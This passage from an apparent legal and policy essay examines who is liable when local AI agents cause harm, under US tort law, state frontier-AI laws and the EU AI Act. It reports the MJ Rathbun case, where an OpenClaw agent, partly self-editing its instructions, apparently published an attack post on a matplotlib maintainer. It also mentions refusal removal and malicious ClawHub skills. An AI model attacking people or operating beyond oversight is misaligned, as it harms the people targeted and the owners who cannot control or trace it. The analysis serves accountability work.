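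| Download site | Accounts, download counts and complaints | Its own copy of the model | Fees from business customers | Easy to find; may claim section 230 protection |
| Agent-software maker | Very little about individual users | Default settings and new versions | Nothing, if it gives the software away | Easy to find, but did not choose this model |
| Skill author | What the skill is for | The skill's code | Nothing, or a small price | Often pseudonymous |
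| Seller | Which parts it combined, and perhaps the buyer's name | The whole package at the time of sale | The price of the device | Usually the easiest to find and sue |
| User | His own plan | Everything after the purchase | Whatever he gains from the misuse | Clearly liable, but may have no money |

The seller is the obvious party to sue, especially in the United States, where strict liability can reach every business that sells a defective product, not only the manufacturer. Many states protect a shop that only passed on a sealed product, but often not when the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. This seller would struggle to qualify for this protection anyway, because it selected the model and sold the device as its own.

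The laboratory has a better defence. A component supplier is generally liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the finished product. The laboratory supplied a model that refused such requests, and it took no part in designing the device.

Free software usually comes with a disclaimer. The MIT licence, which covers OpenClaw, says the software's authors are not liable for any claim arising from it. The injured woman is not bound by the licence because she never agreed to it, but the seller is, and may have to compensate her without being able to recover anything from the authors.

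How much the seller pays depends on how state law divides liability. Suppose a jury puts the woman's losses at $500,000 and assigns 80% of the responsibility to the user, 15% to the seller and 5% to the hobbyist, whom nobody can trace. If each party owes only its own share, she collects $75,000 from the seller and probably nothing from the others. If liability is "joint and several", she can collect the whole $500,000 from the seller, which then has to seek the others' shares from them.

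In Texas, a defendant generally owes more than its share only if it bears over half the responsibility. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills but not for pain and suffering. The Restatement (Third) of Torts recommends that a defendant at fault for failing to protect the victim from a particular kind of deliberate wrong also pay the wrongdoer's share. In a state that follows this rule, a seller found 15% responsible could owe all the damages.

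The EU's new product liability directive makes it more likely that a victim will have a supplier to sue. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, against a company that stores and ships the product. A shop becomes liable if it cannot name one of these parties within a month of the victim's request. Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. A hobbyist who modified a model and charged nothing for it would probably escape liability, but a company that installed the hobbyist's model would not.

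### The MJ Rathbun incident

An incident in February 2026 shows how little a victim may be able to discover. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. *12th February 2026* (Willison, 2026) describes how Shambaugh closed a small speed improvement proposed by a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which belonged to an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun. The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked him for rejecting its code.

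Shambaugh reconstructed the account's activity with help from a reader. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that the account worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The activity shows that software was running the account, but a person could have ordered the attack and left the software running overnight.

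The operator later came forward anonymously. In an account Shambaugh published on The Shamblog, the operator called the project a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers, so no one company saw everything it did. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

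The agent's standing instructions called it a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down", but also told it not to be an "asshole". OpenClaw lets an agent edit the file containing these instructions, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. Only the operator had the file's history and their own messages, which could have settled the question.

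The AI Incident Database still lists both the deployer and the language model as unknown. Shambaugh responded publicly to the attack and asked the operator to shut the agent down. The agent's GitHub account then became inactive. He does not mention a lawsuit in his posts.

Shambaugh could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to order GitHub to disclose its account records. American courts usually want evidence of a valid claim before they unmask an anonymous speaker, and the records might have led only to a disposable email address. Defamation also requires a false statement of fact. An accusation of prejudice is usually an opinion, although Shambaugh wrote that the post contained factual errors. If he had found the operator, he could have argued that the operator was careless to let an agent publish articles about real people without anyone reading them first.

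A claim against anyone else would have been weak. The OpenClaw project supplied a general-purpose program, and each model provider may have seen only fragments of the work. As far as is publicly known, no commercial seller was involved.

### What state AI laws demand

Three states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York amended its act in March to align it with California's.

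All three laws apply to "frontier developers", defined as anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. All frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. "Large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that only Illinois requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

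A small seller of local agents falls far below the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text used in training. An eight-billion-parameter model, which fits on an ordinary laptop when compressed, therefore takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, about 1/140 of the threshold. Retraining it on 10 million tokens to change its behaviour takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, about one 200-millionth of the threshold.

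Someone who removes the refusals from a much larger model is probably outside these laws too. A model's total computation includes its original training, but *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computation. This most naturally means that a modifier counts only the computation it used itself. A company that only installs a finished model has done no training.

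The laws cover the developer of a very large open-weight model, because their definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue limit will still exempt many of their developers from the main duties. In California and New York, the penalties for failing to publish or report also apply only to large developers.

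Most misuse of local agents would not be reportable even if the developer were covered. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. An agent that cheated 10,000 people out of $20,000 each would cause only $200 million of losses. The case of the man who tracked down his former partner also falls far below these thresholds.

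Victims cannot sue under these laws either. Attorneys general enforce them, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. In the other two states, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. It also leaves existing legal duties in place, so a victim could still sue for negligence and use a developer's failure to follow its own published plan as evidence.

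California's legislature chose these limits to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A state department must review the definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. The review could lead to the law covering less powerful models, but the law would still not deal with ordinary crime.

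### What the EU AI Act demands

The EU AI Act has no minimum revenue, so it covers small companies too. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most agents count as "AI systems" under the Act, though not necessarily as "high-risk" ones. A company that sells an agent under its own name is normally the provider of that system, even if it did not train the model.

Most of the Act's demanding rules apply only to high-risk systems, such as those intended for use in education or the justice system. A general home assistant usually isn't high-risk, but a seller that markets the same agent for screening job applicants would make it so. Legislators have delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The ban on nudification systems also applies to ordinary agents, as does a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI,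 which could cover an agent that writes to strangers.

Under separate rules, providers of general-purpose models must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, is exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

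The European Commission's guidelines treat a modifier as a new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. For the eight-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. The retraining described above would fall short of it by a factor of 500,000. The threshold measures only computation, but removing a model's refusals can greatly change its risks with almost no computation.

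| Party | California, New York and Illinois laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large company with a model above 10²⁶ operations | Covered, with the heaviest duties | Covered, including the systemic-risk duties |
| Developer of a small open-weight model | Not covered for that model | Covered, with lighter duties if the model is free and open-source |
| Hobbyist who removes refusals | Not covered | Normally not covered as a model provider |
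| Small company selling a local agent | Not covered | Covered as a system provider, usually with few duties |

Gardhouse and her co-authors find that the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models demands much more, but it is addressed to the models' developers, so it does little once somebody else removes the safeguards. Gardhouse and her co-authors also argue that agents worsen a "many-hands problem". The Act relies on each provider passing information down the chain, and agents make it harder for any one party to know enough. The open-source exemption adds to this difficulty for a seller, which can run a model from its published weights but cannot learn from them what the developer found in safety tests.

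### Federal moves against state laws

President Trump has tried to override state AI laws without an act of Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can implicitly override conflicting state AI laws.

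The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state law. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but lawsuits and funding threats can still pressure legislators. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The effect has been limited elsewhere. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning.

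Congress can override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan called for a version that would displace only state laws less protective than the federal law. Congress has not passed either version.

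For the seller of a local agent, the bill's exceptions matter more than its ban. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would preserve generally applicable law and state rules for companies that deploy AI. Negligence, product liability and fraud law would therefore remain. California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, would probably remain too, because it concerns none of the three areas the bill covers.

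### Ways to trace and compensate

Shambaugh wants rules that identify agents, trace their owners, make operators liable and require platforms to enforce these rules. In his case, GitHub could have required the agent's account to be linked to a verified person, and disclosed the name only under a court order. That would help against careless operators, who have no reason to evade this requirement, but honest contributors who work under pseudonyms would have to trust GitHub with their names.

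Download sites are promising targets for new duties because they are few and easy to find. *Web 4.0 and the Accountability Vacuum* (Tews and Kolpakov, 2026) describes an attack on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill store, in which criminals uploaded more than 1,100 malicious skills within 60 days of the program's launch. The skills tricked users into running commands that stole their passwords and cryptocurrency. Tews and Kolpakov propose mandatory reporting of malicious packages, coordinated powers to remove them, audits, and liability for stores that fail to act.

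Those skills harmed the agents' owners, whereas the injured woman neither owns nor uses the device. A store can easily justify removing a skill that steals passwords. A people-search skill that journalists and debt collectors use lawfully, or a model without refusals that security testers need, is a much harder case. A duty to respond to specific complaints and keep uploaders' contact details would fit these cases better than a duty to remove anything that somebody might misuse. Neither duty would remove copies that people had already downloaded.

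Compulsory insurance would help when a seller can't afford to pay damages. Almost every US state requires drivers to carry insurance for harm they cause to others, and a legislature could require the same of companies that sell agents. But such a policy pays only if the seller is liable. Requiring users to buy insurance would not guarantee payment either, because liability policies normally exclude harm that the policyholder caused deliberately.

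A compensation fund could pay victims without proof that the seller was at fault. In Britain, motor insurers finance a body that compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. On the invented figures used earlier, in which one device in 20,000 causes a $150,000 injury, a similar fund for agents would cost $7.50 a device. If the fund also covered harm done with free software, and that software had as many users and the same rate of misuse, the levy on each device would double to $15, and honest customers would be paying for crimes committed with products that nobody sold. Nobody yet has the data to set such a levy sensibly.

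Mukherjee and Chang's proposal, "operational agency", deals with fault rather than money. It would map how each party's choices contributed to a harm. For the home assistant, the map would show the laboratory's release, the hobbyist's alteration, the seller's choice of a people-search skill and a model that does not refuse requests, and the user's request. The court could then ask what each party should have foreseen and how easily they could have prevented it. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility among so many defendants.

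The approach works only if the evidence survives and somebody can identify the defendants. In the MJ Rathbun case, a map would have had blanks for the operator, the models and the history of the instructions. One remedy would be to require agents to keep a tamper-evident record on the owner's machine. To preserve privacy, the record would leave the machine only under a court order. A criminal could still wipe the disk, but the record would be useful against an operator who was merely careless.

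Some legislators would reduce developers' liability instead. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill would not protect a small seller, who could become an even more attractive defendant in cases of critical harm because the victim could no longer sue a protected developer for negligence.

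### The open-source objection

People who publish open models and software object that duties on upstream developers would burden lawful sharing. A hosted provider can charge customers enough to cover possible lawsuits, but someone who gives a model away earns nothing from the copies and cannot see or recall them. If that person were liable for whatever strangers did after altering the model, the safe choice would be not to publish. Large companies could absorb the risk or keep their models on their own servers, so universities, volunteers and the people who rely on their work would lose most.

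In 2024, a California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed safety duties on developers of very expensive models, including duties covering many altered versions of those models. Critics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, warned that it would discourage open release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly because he thought a law based on a model's size would miss dangerous smaller models and ignore how people used the models. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires transparency from developers but does not make them liable for what others do with their models.

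Defenders of upstream duties reply that victims never agreed to bear the harm free software causes, and that a developer can take some precautions before release better than anyone downstream, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or testing how easily the model's refusals can be removed. Limiting the duty to these steps would answer much of the objection, because the developer would be responsible for its own work and not for every later alteration. Even this limited duty would be expensive for a small team, which is a good reason to apply it only to models capable of very serious harm.

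The EU's product liability directive instead distinguishes between commercial and non-commercial supply. This places responsibility on the company that chose the parts, tested the combination or failed to, and set a price that could include insurance. It is the best default for ordinary misuse, and it leaves volunteers free to share their work. But if the user assembled the agent from free parts, the victim can sue only the user.

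Neither side of the argument fully fits the hobbyist who removes a model's refusals. The hobbyist has deliberately removed a safeguard, unlike the laboratory, but has made no money, unlike the seller, and may have done it for security testers. A general duty of care would be hard to enforce against someone using a pseudonym and would deter legitimate research. It would be more practical to hold the hobbyist liable for promoting the model for unlawful use, and to hold any company that sells the model responsible for its decision to sell it.
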